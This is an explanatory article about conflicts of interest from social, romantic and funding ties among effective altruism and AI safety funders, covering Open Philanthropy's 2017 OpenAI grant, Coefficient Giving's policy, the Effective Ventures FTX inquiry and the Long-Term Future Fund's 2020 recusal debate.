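# Conflicts of interest from social, romantic and funding ties in effective altruism and AI safety

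## How funding, work and private life overlap

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. It began in Britain, spread to Silicon Valley, and became a large, early source of money for AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. A handful of funders supply most of that money. Their grantmakers, who investigate or decide on grants, often move in the same circles as the people and organisations that receive the money. A grantmaker may be a grantee's friend, housemate or partner.

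The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. These estimates come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving money, and many are best guesses based on public information.

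| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | Who does the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | about 30 grant staff on AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | about 13 staff on AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | part-time recommenders |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | about 8 staff |
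| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 2 staff |

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, is much smaller. Historically it gave about $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants, and its part-time staff together work roughly the hours of one full-time employee. But it funds individuals and new projects, so one of its grants may be a person's whole income.

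Personal contact matters more in this field than it would at a foundation that funds through open calls. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its staff's research rather than through applications. Macroscopic also finds most of its grantees itself and, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, does not respond to most proposals. Grantmakers who work this way have to know the people in the field because it is so small.

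Most respondents to the *EA Survey 2024* lived outside the major hubs, with 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 geographic distribution of EAs*, drawn from the 2019 survey, found that Oxford and Cambridge had the most EAs relative to their population, and that the Bay Area had many even for a metropolitan area of its size. The hubs matter because the institutions are there. The Centre for Effective Altruism developed in Oxford. Silicon Valley had the AI companies, and according to *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, EA found its most loyal audience there, including many of the company's early safety staff.

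People who move to a hub such as the Bay Area for work tend to be young and to know few others there. High rents in the Bay Area lead them to share group houses, often with colleagues or people they met at a conference. Some of them later become grantmakers.

### Conflicts of interest and their remedies

A conflict of interest is a private interest or relationship that could sway an official decision, or could reasonably seem to. A person can have one without having done anything wrong. The Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity*, the regulator's guidance for trustees in England and Wales, distinguishes financial conflicts from conflicts of loyalty. A financial conflict arises when a trustee, or someone connected to the trustee, could get money or another benefit from a decision. A conflict of loyalty arises when the decision involves someone to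 whom the trustee has ties, such as a spouse, employer or friend.

Most ties in EA are based on loyalty rather than money, but shared housing can involve both. If a grantee rents a room from a grantmaker, the grant may end up paying the grantmaker's rent.

Conflicts can also be actual or perceived. A grantmaker who reviews a partner's application has an actual conflict, even if the review is scrupulous. If the grantmaker instead shared a house with the applicant years ago, they may feel no bias, but a rejected rival who hears about the house can't know that. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers both kinds. The Charity Commission warns that even the appearance of a conflict can damage a charity.

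Funders have four usual remedies. The mildest is internal disclosure, which means telling colleagues or a legal team about the relationship. At Coefficient Giving, each grant investigator keeps a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, mentors, former employers and other ties that might overlap with their grants, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a response, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer, or taking the investigator off the grant. Outsiders don't see this process and have to trust that it works.

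Public disclosure, usually in a note beside the published grant, lets outsiders judge a conflict for themselves. It also reduces the privacy of two people, one of whom may not work for the funder. Open Philanthropy used to publish such notes but generally stopped in August 2017, partly because some seemed to intrude needlessly on staff and grantees, according to its Relationship Disclosure Policy.

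Recusal can mean stepping aside fully or only in part. For a financial conflict, the Charity Commission's minimum is that the trustee declares it, leaves the discussion, takes no part in the decision and does not count towards the quorum. For a low-risk conflict of loyalty, the trustee may stay in the room but not vote. Julia Wise, who has long handled complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, suggests in *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023) that a conflicted grantmaker could share information and leave the final recommendation to others, because people often know most about the projects they are closest to.

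The strictest remedy is to ban the relationship or the role. Wise recommends that grantmakers not ask out or date anyone to whom they have made a grant, unless time has passed and one of the two has changed jobs. This is meant to keep people from starting or staying in a relationship because it might affect their funding. Coefficient Giving is less strict about roles, and generally discourages its staff from joining grantees' boards. One grantmaking programme that Wise quotes lets people propose grants to friends, employees and even themselves, with extra screening, but regards a romantic partner as an insurmountable conflict.

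These remedies come from workplaces, and Wise doubts that workplace rules are enough. Ordinary policies cover situations such as a contract for a brother's company or two colleagues who start dating. A grantmaker in a small community has a different problem, because everyone they meet socially may see them as a possible source of funding. Wise would have grantmakers disclose friendships and shared housing but not recuse themselves over them, since requiring recusal for every friendship could leave nobody to make the decision.

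Polyamory, having more than one romantic relationship at a time with everyone's knowledge, can increase the number of relationships a grantmaker needs to declare. A monogamous grantmaker has one current partner to declare. A grantmaker with three partners, each of whom has two other partners, also has up to six metamours (partners' other partners), so grant applications from up to nine people might raise a conflict-of-interest question. Former partners would add to that number.

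*Polyamory and dating in the EA community*, written anonymously by a polyamorous woman in the Bay Area, makes the same point about metamours and past relationships. It adds that jobs in EA change quickly, so someone who is only a date this year may be an employer or a grantmaker within a few years. The writer and her partner have agreed not to date anyone the other works closely with.

Declaring a conflict that involves a metamour (a partner's other partner) is also harder, because the grantmaker has to reveal something about the private lives of two other people who may not have agreed to it. Wise's solution is to let grantmakers say only that they have a conflict and should not be involved, without the programme asking for more. Casual relationships are even harder to classify, and a rule for grantmakers would need to settle which ones count. A Bay Area woman, quoted in forum comments posted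 by Another Anonymous Account, described a community with many casual romantic connections, which to her "doesn't seem clearly good or bad".

### Effective Ventures and FTX

The best-documented conflict of interest in EA arose from funding and work ties rather than romance. Effective Ventures Foundation UK was one of two linked charities that housed several EA organisations, including the Centre for Effective Altruism. One of its funders was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. One Effective Ventures trustee was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which the foundation had created.

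FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later Effective Ventures reported itself to the charity regulator, which opened a statutory inquiry in December. The charity was then holding £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. Two of its trustees had ties to FTX, and the other trustees excluded them from decisions about the bankruptcy. The charity later returned about $4.2 million under a settlement.

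The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (May 2024) criticized how the board had worked before FTX's collapse. Two trustees also had roles at the FTX Foundation, and it was unclear at any given time which organization they were acting for. The charity's governing document had provisions for managing conflicts, but trustees and staff had received no formal training or guidance on what a conflict was or how to raise one. Until October 2022, a month before the bankruptcy, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined.

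Even so, the Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, or of any trustee acting against the charity's interests. It concluded that the lack of a process had put the charity at risk, although no issues had arisen in practice. Both trustees resigned during the inquiry.

Readers may differ on how reassuring that is. A board that does not ask about conflicts will have fewer records of them for an investigator to find. But the Commission used its legal powers several times to get documents from trustees and third parties, so it did not depend on the charity's own account. Its wider casework also suggests that the usual problem is a gap in training. The Charity Commission's April 2026 press release, *Unmanaged conflicts of interest increase risk of financial abuse in charities*, attributed most unmanaged conflicts to a lack of awareness rather than deliberate wrongdoing.

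Sam Bankman-Fried, who led FTX, was at times in a romantic relationship with Caroline Ellison, the head of FTX's sister trading firm, Alameda Research. Ellison testified about the relationship at his criminal trial in October 2023. The Commission's inquiry dealt only with the charity and did not examine the relationship.

### What reporters found

The collapse of FTX led reporters to look into the rest of the movement. In February 2023 TIME published an investigation based on interviews with more than 30 people, most of them current or former effective altruists and the rest people who lived alongside them. Seven women alleged misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. Other people corroborated their accounts, as did messages and documents from the time.

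Much of the article concerned housing. In one San Francisco group house, where about a third of the residents were EAs, two co-leaders held the lease, managed the rent money and handled arrivals and departures. When a former girlfriend accused one of them of sexual misconduct in late 2021, the residents debated the matter in a shared document and then turned to an informal mediator. The accuser felt that the man's important career had been a focus of the talks. He denied the allegations, and the mediator told TIME that others had misrepresented her words. In a separate dispute, the same mediator handled a complaint against a man she was dating. Although she said she did not regard this as an official mediation, it was a plain conflict of interest, and there was no institution overseeing the process.

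One of TIME's sources later warned other women about Silicon Valley "hacker houses." In *Why I spoke to TIME magazine*, she wrote that a few men often control the lease and also hold a good deal of social and financial power.

Keerthana Gopalakrishnan told TIME that men at informal EA gatherings had pressed her to join polyamorous groups three times in one year. Several women said that the men who did this recruiting often controlled career opportunities. One woman was an undergraduate when she began dating a man with senior roles at two EA-aligned organisations, after he spoke at a conference. Another flew to Britain for a job interview and discovered that she was expected to stay at the home of the influential man who had arranged it. Effective Ventures later investigated that case because the man had become one of its trustees. Many of the women asked for anonymity because so few people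 and organisations control the good jobs.

Wise, replying for the Centre for Effective Altruism, accepted that there had been harassment but questioned whether the movement was the cause. Wise said that some of the accused had only attended an event years before, and that it was hard to separate problems in effective altruism from those in the Bay Area or society at large. Wise had received roughly 20 complaints a year over seven years, ranging from uncomfortable comments to serious allegations. Because the movement had no membership roll, it was not possible to calculate a rate of complaints and compare it with rates elsewhere.

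The centre's Community Health team, which handles complaints about people in the community, then went through each case in the comments on *EA sexual harassment and abuse*, a forum thread about the article. It had already barred the accused co-leader of the San Francisco house from its events, and almost five years earlier it had banned a man who resembled another of the accused. The team had not known about two of the relationships between students and older or more senior men. In the same thread, a commenter listed what they thought raised the risk in EA: shared housing, people getting money for their own projects directly from someone in the community, and above all the mixing of personal and professional life. The commenter added that these things can also have benefits.

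Bloomberg published its own feature on 7 March 2023, a month after the TIME article.

The cases in TIME are about jobs, introductions and housing, and none centers on a grantmaker who approved a partner's grant. They show how much one well-placed person could control at once, and why someone with less power might hesitate to complain, but they are weak evidence about how funders make decisions.

### How common the ties are

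No public count seems to exist of grantmakers who are friends, housemates or partners of their grantees. The nearest figures are poor ones about polyamory. TIME found no current data on its prevalence in EA and cited a former EA data scientist's estimate of about 30%. *Polyamory and dating in the EA community* gives the opinion that most EAs are not polyamorous, and repeats a secondhand estimate of perhaps 60% for the Bay Area. One survey figure comes from LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, which overlaps heavily with EA in the Bay Area. *Polyamory is Rational* (2019) reports that 17% of the Americans in a 2014 LessWrong survey were consensually non-monogamous, compared with roughly 5% of Americans overall.

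These numbers could all be right, since they describe different groups. But they are weak evidence about conflicts of interest in grantmaking, which come from ties between a funder's staff and its applicants, whether or not anyone involved is polyamorous. Two monogamous housemates have a conflict if one works for a funder and the other applies to it.

The most direct claim, that funding and romantic relationships were often mixed to a disturbing degree, came from an anonymous EA Forum post in early 2023. The writer, who was explaining why people there criticised funders from throwaway "burner" accounts, conceded that the claim was hard to prove. The writer's employer depended on Open Philanthropy's money, and speaking openly might have put that funding at risk. The post also described a shared Bay Area office where Open Philanthropy's staff worked alongside people from organisations it funded.

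That post deserves some weight as testimony, but it is weak evidence of how common these conflicts are. One of its more checkable claims, that a funder had bailed out a 2022 conference after the event, was wrong. The organiser gave the dates of three grant approvals, all before the conference opened, and the writer withdrew the claim. Commenters also pointed out that several anonymous accounts reporting the same thing could come from one person. Another commenter doubted that any grantmaker was approving money for a partner, because the damage to their reputation would be so great, but had no records to support this either.

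Better evidence comes from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which states in the public summary of its policy that many of its team members are actively involved in, or have close personal ties to, the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It has no obvious reason to exaggerate this. However, the summary gives no numbers, and the lists where the funder's investigators record those ties are internal.

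## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and its disclosure rules

Open Philanthropy (2017) publicly disclosed one of those ties. In March 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, a non-profit research lab started in 2015. The grant was for general support, paid at $10 million a year for three years. It also began a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

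Near the end of its write-up, Open Philanthropy added two sentences headed "Relationship disclosures". Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the money funded. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, the leading labs would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk, so a funder that cared about safety should get close to one of those labs. It looked for organisations outside universities and government that were trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI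 and DeepMind fitted best. OpenAI was also in San Francisco, like Open Philanthropy, and its leaders seemed to share the funder's values.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. The grant was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in AI risk, and Open Philanthropy wrote that explaining its full thinking on the size would be "prohibitively difficult".

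Open Philanthropy counted the existing "informal relationships" between its staff and OpenAI's as an advantage because they would help communication. Its view that OpenAI was one of the two leading candidates drew largely on its technical advisers. At least two of them worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy did not specify which advisers it had relied on. It also talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations, which would have been some check, but the write-up does not mention Karnofsky or the two advisers stepping aside.

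The advisers were right about OpenAI's importance, but it is much less clear whether the board seat made OpenAI safer. Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews and a fuller one after three years, in part to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Karnofsky sat on the board until 2021. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that the Amodeis left in late 2020, partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and giving safety research less weight. This is some evidence that the partnership did not work as intended, though nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved without it.

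### The argument for funding friends

Karnofsky had defended this kind of grantmaking a year earlier in *Hits-based Giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy. The essay starts from expected value, the size of a benefit multiplied by the chance of getting it. For example, one $1 million grant might be certain to prevent 500 deaths, while another has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. The second also prevents 500 deaths on average (0.1 × 5,000), so Karnofsky would treat the two as equally promising. A funder who thinks this way can accept many failures, as a venture capitalist does, because a few very large successes may account for most of the good it does. He cited the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farming research behind the Green Revolution as one example.

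Any rule that would screen out the rare huge success is then a bad rule, even if sensible elsewhere. Karnofsky counted a very strong aversion to conflicts of interest among such rules. His interest in effective altruism had led him to befriend, and live with, people who shared it. If he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the opinions he valued most, and might miss one of the few projects that mattered. He thought the problem was even bigger for staff who specialised in a single field, since they tended to have the deepest social ties there.

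He wrote that it was sometimes "difficult to disentangle the case for a grant from the relationships around it", and that the risk of not being objective was much higher in those situations. Open Philanthropy's safeguards were to tell decision-makers about relevant connections, look hard for counter-arguments, have key staff understand the main issues for themselves, ask how a relationship might be distorting their view, and get input from colleagues who had no such ties.

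In this argument Karnofsky considered only a rule that would bar his friends from advising him or applying for grants. A milder rule would leave them eligible but have a colleague make the decision instead of him. This has a drawback too, because *Hits-based Giving* also favours leaving decisions to the single best-informed person, who is often the one with the friendships. But that person can put much of what they know in a memo for the colleague to weigh.

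Bias can also distort the estimate of a grant's expected benefit. Suppose affection for an applicant leads a grantmaker to see a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 2%. The expected benefit falls from 500 deaths prevented to 100, and the safe grant would have been five times better. The grantmaker would probably never find out, since a funder who expects nine grants in ten to fail learns little from one more failure. A hits-based funder therefore has more reason than most to worry about bias, because bias takes longer to detect from its results.

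Close ties bring knowledge that an application rarely shows. A housemate may know whether a researcher finishes projects or admits mistakes, but may also find it painful to turn down the researcher's application.

### The end of routine public disclosure

In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships by default and took most of its past disclosures off its website. It kept a few where people had already discussed the relationship publicly, or where readers needed it to understand the basic case for the grant. The OpenAI disclosure stayed up. Open Philanthropy edited *Hits-based Giving* to match the new practice and added a footnote about the change.

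Besides privacy, Open Philanthropy cited its changing view of which information was important to share. It could still disclose a relationship publicly when that would help other donors learn from its work. Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and decision-makers had to consider them before approving a grant.

The privacy argument is strong for a junior employee whose partner works at a grantee, but weaker for an executive director who is joining the grantee's board. Removing old disclosures also protected privacy less than withholding new ones would, since the information had already been public, and it made past grants harder to examine.

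The main objection is that outsiders can no longer check grants for conflicts of interest. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy could now make a grant like the OpenAI one without publicly mentioning the relationships. The people approving the grant would still know about them, so the decision need not be worse. But the approvers are the investigator's colleagues, and in 2017 the person with the closest ties was their boss. The Long-Term Future Fund chose public disclosure instead.

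The same forum thread began with a request for Open Philanthropy to publish its conflict-of-interest policy, as some other foundations had. One commenter could offer only an older policy from when Open Philanthropy was part of GiveWell. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had put a summary of its own policy online.

### The current policy

The successor to that summary describes how Coefficient Giving handles a conflict today:

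1. Each grant investigator lists personal ties and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, including anyone who supports the investigator financially.
2. The investigator updates the list at least once a year, and preferably whenever something changes. Coefficient Giving will not hold excessive disclosure against anyone, but may treat a failure to disclose as a performance issue.
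3. The legal team reviews the list, consulting leadership and sometimes the investigator. It considers how intense the conflict is, whether another reasonable reviewer is available, and how likely bias or the appearance of unfairness is.
4. It recommends a remedy, up to full recusal.
5. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the remedy.

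Staff report other conflicts to the legal team, preferably after telling their manager. They need prior approval for any outside payment, even at market rates, and must disclose offers of free travel or event tickets.

The 2025 summary from Open Philanthropy is similar, with some differences in what it spells out.

| Subject | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, current |
| --- | --- | --- |
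| Types of conflict | Situational (a single transaction) and relational (a continuing tie), with examples | One general definition |
| Result of legal review | A "material conflicts" list with steps the investigator must take | Recommended measures |
| Gifts from grantees | Refuse if socially acceptable; disclose any worth over $50 | Same |
| Nonprofit boards | No section | Discouraged, especially at grantees; allowed under some conditions |
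| Personal investments | No trading in restricted companies or on inside information | Same |

Coefficient Giving now describes "recommended" measures where the older rules listed required steps. This may only be shorter wording rather than a loosening, since the same passage later refers to "required" steps. The older rules gave useful examples, including a grantee executive married to a member of the funder's staff and an investigator handling a grant to a friend or romantic partner. Coefficient Giving has also added a section on boards to its public rules. It explains that a director's duty of loyalty to the organisation can clash with their job at the funder, and suggests observing board meetings instead of serving as a director.

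Under these rules, Coefficient Giving would discourage a seat like Karnofsky's at OpenAI. His engagement and his housemates would presumably go on his list, although the summary does not name housemates as a category. The summary also has no separate procedure for a conflict involving the chief executive, in which the legal team would be reviewing the person in charge.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic

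The relationships disclosed in 2017 outlasted the grant. After leaving OpenAI, the Amodeis and five former colleagues founded Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became Anthropic's president. Karnofsky was still helping to run the largest funder of AI safety, so his wife's company could gain or lose from research and policy work that his employer paid for.

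While exploring work on AI safety standards, Karnofsky wrote on the EA Forum that his wife had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and that she had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He often mentioned this conflict of interest at the start of meetings, and thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice without holding formal powers. In another exchange, he edited a post to say that she held significant Anthropic equity, but declined to give the amount. He also objected to people inferring his views on particular questions from his marriage, and said they had reached wrong conclusions this way more than once.

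Karnofsky later left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a policy research institute, partly to make his role in the funder's decisions less ambiguous, given his marriage. A forum commenter replied that the conflict seemed more alarming if he was influencing national policy, because he might be among the people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development. Karnofsky answered that his wife's equity was hers to sell or keep, that it carried important voting rights, and that he could not claim to be impartial even if she sold all of it. He added that he would pause AI development worldwide if it were up to him, and that most of what he advocated would, if anything, lower the value of the shares.

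His point about selling is good, since a spouse's career and reputation would still be at stake. For the same reason, disclosure alone probably cannot remove such a conflict. Giving up authority over grants did more, because it took him out of the decisions.

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. According to Mathews and Goldman, he works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. He focuses on the policy's design, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and not to his wife, but he is helping to write safety rules for a company that his wife and brother-in-law lead. Anthropic had not announced the appointment but confirmed it when the reporters asked.

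Critics had already raised a wider version of the problem in 2023, when Anthropic named the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is a body outside the company's ordinary shareholders that can choose some of its directors. One forum commenter was surprised to see Open Philanthropy's network "taking all of the powerful roles" and went through the five trustees:

- Jason Matheny had started an organisation with over $40 million from Open Philanthropy.
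- Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that had received over $100 million from it.
- Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell.
- Zach Robinson had worked at Open Philanthropy for three years.
- Paul Christiano had advised it since 2012.

These ties vary a lot in strength. Having once worked for a funder is a weak reason to favour a company because the funder's former head married someone there. Running a charity that still depends on the funder is a stronger reason, if the funder or its donors care what happens to the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for a stock market listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". That deals with financial conflicts, but a trustee with no shares could still have a conflict of loyalty. Such a conflict would matter because the trust can now elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

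Matheny and Christiano had left by the following spring. Anthropic has since appointed Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, so the 2023 criticism applies more to the original trustees than to the current ones.

### The main donor's shares

Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, also invested in Anthropic's $124 million Series A, an early funding round. When a forum commenter listed this among Open Philanthropy's conflicts of interest, another called that "a big stretch" because Moskovitz had not invested through Open Philanthropy.

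The reply is right that grant money did not buy the shares, but anyone with both a private stake and a say in official decisions has a conflict of interest, whatever the source of the money. In *Hits-based Giving*, Karnofsky wrote that every grant needed his approval and Cari Tuna's. Tuna is married to Moskovitz, and the two invested in Anthropic together. If she still approved grants when they invested, she had a financial interest in an AI company while deciding on AI safety grants. A grant to a group campaigning for strict limits on AI could have reduced the value of her shares.

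In early 2025, the couple moved their Anthropic shares, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz, who had also been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

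The transfer removes Moskovitz's personal gain, and his statement suggests that the investment has not kept him from criticising the company. But if the nonprofit funds AI safety grants, a higher share price still means a larger grant budget. The nonprofit is unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell whether it funds such grants or still holds the shares.

Much more Anthropic money may be coming. The company went public in November 2026, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely main channel for the new wealth.

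The technology site TNW argued in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on what those companies were worth. That could make it unstable. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but closer to $1 trillion nine days later, on 28 November, Nolan reported. A safety group that relied on donations tied to the share price would lose money if its warnings helped push the price down.

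So far, financial ties have not stopped people in AI safety from attacking Anthropic. More than 100 protesters, including a former Anthropic researcher, gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and some prominent figures in the field now regard the company as a threat. But most of the new money has yet to arrive, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

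## The Long-Term Future Fund and when a grantmaker should step aside

Open Philanthropy got most of its money from one couple and could tell them privately about its grantmakers' relationships. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised money from the public. Most of its donors knew only what it published, so they had more reason to want it to publish conflicts of interest.

On 5 February 2020, Oliver Habryka posted *Request for Feedback*, a draft conflict of interest policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, on the EA Forum. He was one of the fund's members, who investigated applications and voted on them. Until then, the fund had no firm definition of a conflict. A member would note a possible conflict beside the application in a shared spreadsheet, and the other members would decide whether that person should withdraw from the vote.

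The draft sorted relationships by what a member had to do about them:

- **Step aside from the vote:** a current partner, a partner until less than a year ago, or close family.
- **Step aside, or vote and have the tie published with the grant:** a housemate, a metamour, or a "substantial" relationship that ended more than a year ago. Habryka suggested more than three dates, or more than two weeks, as the test of "substantial". The same rule applied if the member's partner or a very close friend worked for the applicant or depended on them for money.
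- **Disclose, but still vote:** a close friend, meaning someone the member had seen for about four hours a month over the past year. This also covered partners in a project with at least $10,000 or 50 hours of work at stake.
- **Do nothing:** an ordinary friend.

Another, non-binding list covered cases that are harder to define, including applicants who were desperate for money, people the member had argued with online, and anyone the member would find unusually hard to turn down.

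The fund did not generally publish recusals. A member whose relationship with an applicant had ended 18 months earlier could therefore step aside and keep the relationship private, or vote and have it published. The fund also did not publish rejections, so it would not have published the conflicts behind them. If a member turned down a former partner out of resentment, donors would not find out. Habryka conceded that this left many decisions without accountability.

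A separate policy, which the Centre for Effective Altruism was drafting for all its funds, covered conflicts involving a member's own employer. The two drafts seem inconsistent about a partner's employer. The centre's draft treated it as the member's own organisation and so required recusal, while Habryka's called only for disclosure. Habryka's draft supplemented the centre's, so the stricter rule would presumably have applied.

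### The argument over recusal

Several commenters thought the draft was too lenient. Will Bradshaw wanted members to step aside over close friendships and active collaborations, and to disclose ordinary friendships. Ozzie Gooen asked why a member who knew an applicant couldn't leave the decision to the others.

Habryka replied that the others rarely knew enough. All the members were part-time, and the whole committee could spend no more than about an hour on each grant. Usually only one or two members could judge a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. If those members stepped aside, the fund would either pass up the grant or take their word for it. If it took their word, the other members' votes would mostly reflect trust in their colleague, which would make it harder to see who had made the decision.

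Habryka also worried that broad recusal would penalise projects for working closely with grantmakers, and grantmakers for getting to know promising projects. His example was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy's staff had collaborated on the projects that grew into it, and some of them later went to work there. He did not know Open Philanthropy's internal rules, but he doubted that those staff had stepped aside from the grants, since they knew the most about the grants.

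Habryka preferred to let the conflicted member keep their vote, seek more outside references, and let colleagues veto a grant that seemed to result from the relationship. He argued that donors could see a disclosed conflict and complain about it, but could not see the good grants that recusal had prevented. He planned to disclose close friendships for a while and then ask donors whether any of the grants looked bad as a result.

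Ben Pace, another commenter, argued that people can judge their friends fairly. Chief executives often promote or fire colleagues they are close to, and nobody expects them to recuse themselves. But a chief executive usually finds out fairly soon whether a colleague is doing the job, and the company bears the loss from a mistake. A grantmaker may wait years to learn whether a research project was worthwhile, and spends donors' money.

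Jonas Vollmer, who later ran EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, saw little downside to recusal. He said the recused member could still tell colleagues about the applicant, and the colleagues would have to examine the grant more carefully. Habryka disagreed, though he gave no figures. In his experience, recused members stopped arguing for a grant, and the grant then became much less likely if the committee had no other expert.

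Another commenter, Larks, thought a policy that let recused members keep advising was too weak. A judge who steps aside takes no part in the debate or the vote. If the conflicted member's opinion still decides the outcome, Larks argued, the policy has achieved nothing, so other members should research the application themselves. An anonymous commenter suggested a compromise: the recused member could give a recommendation, but the vote would be anonymous or hidden from them. That would help colleagues who were afraid of offending someone, though it would not make them better informed.

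Habryka's argument is strong for projects that only one member understands, but weaker as a defence of letting that member vote. He acknowledged that a single member investigated most grants while the rest provided basic oversight, so the others were already relying on one person's judgment much of the time. Recusal from the vote alone would not have increased that reliance much, and the member would have had to persuade at least one person with no tie to the applicant.

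Hamish Hobbs proposed that a third party decide how to handle each conflict, as in the Australian Public Service. Officials there report any real or perceived conflict to the agency head or a senior manager, who chooses a remedy and records it. The record stays private but is available if someone later complains. Hobbs thought the fund could usually do this with one exchange of emails.

Habryka had raised the idea of a small external board, but he had also seen dysfunctional organisations add board after board until nobody had a personal stake in the outcome. A commenter, HowieL, replied that a board could prevent huge errors even if its members spent very little time on it. This seems right, since it is hard for grantmakers to judge their own bias. An outsider can judge it without understanding the research, although someone still has to evaluate the grant.

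Another suggestion was to recruit more members from outside the Bay Area. Habryka replied that he was already the only member living there. Even so, he expected that requiring recusal for friendship would often leave only one person to vote. Recruiting from elsewhere would not solve the problem if the members all know the same people through their work.

### Privacy and plain wording

One anonymous commenter thought the fund should never publish past relationships, because doing so would deter some people from applying and might make others feel pressured to reveal private information to get a grant. HowieL agreed and found a threshold of two weeks especially intrusive.

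Pace pointed out that grantees could read the fund's write-ups before publication. This keeps them from being surprised by what is published, but an applicant who needs the money may not feel free to object. Michael St. Jules suggested letting applicants ask for a particular member to be recused, either when applying or after seeing the proposed disclosure. Habryka was open to the second option and said the fund could rerun the vote without that member.

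Quiet recusal protects both people's privacy, but donors never learn that there was a conflict. This matters little if the member takes no part in the decision, but the draft required recusal only from the vote. If the member could still brief colleagues, donors would see a grant with no sign that the applicant's partner had helped make the case for it.

Larks compared Open Philanthropy to a private company, whose few owners can see its internal papers, and the LTFF to a public company, whose investors depend on what it discloses. Larks trusted Open Philanthropy's work significantly less because it had stopped publishing most relationships.

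Commenters also argued at length about the draft's language. One imagined a conservative donor reading the small print and being put off by "metamour" and "consumption of drugs". Habryka had listed shared drug use, along with week-long meditation retreats, among the intense experiences that might sway a member. HowieL worried that the fund would look like a place where staff took psychedelics with grantees, even if other funders had the same conflicts and called them "important social relationships". Another commenter thought such details would attract no donors but might deter a few.

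Habryka distrusted this kind of professionalism, which he thought often helped people avoid accountability. He recalled that more than half of the concrete conflicts he had seen lead to abuses of power, in EA and elsewhere, had come from romantic relationships, and that the institutions' general policies had done basically nothing about them. Outsiders cannot check this because, he said, most of the cases were partly confidential, but it is still a good reason for a policy to mention romance explicitly. Larks added that if disclosure persuaded some donors not to give, it was working as intended. Stefan Schubert replied that this depended on the content of the disclosure.

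Precise rules also caused problems. Habryka had lived in group houses with 18 or more people, many of whom he hardly knew, so he suggested that the housemate rule might apply only to homes of up to about seven people. HowieL noted that if there is an exact threshold for friendship and a member doesn't disclose a friendship, the friend can infer that it didn't count as close.

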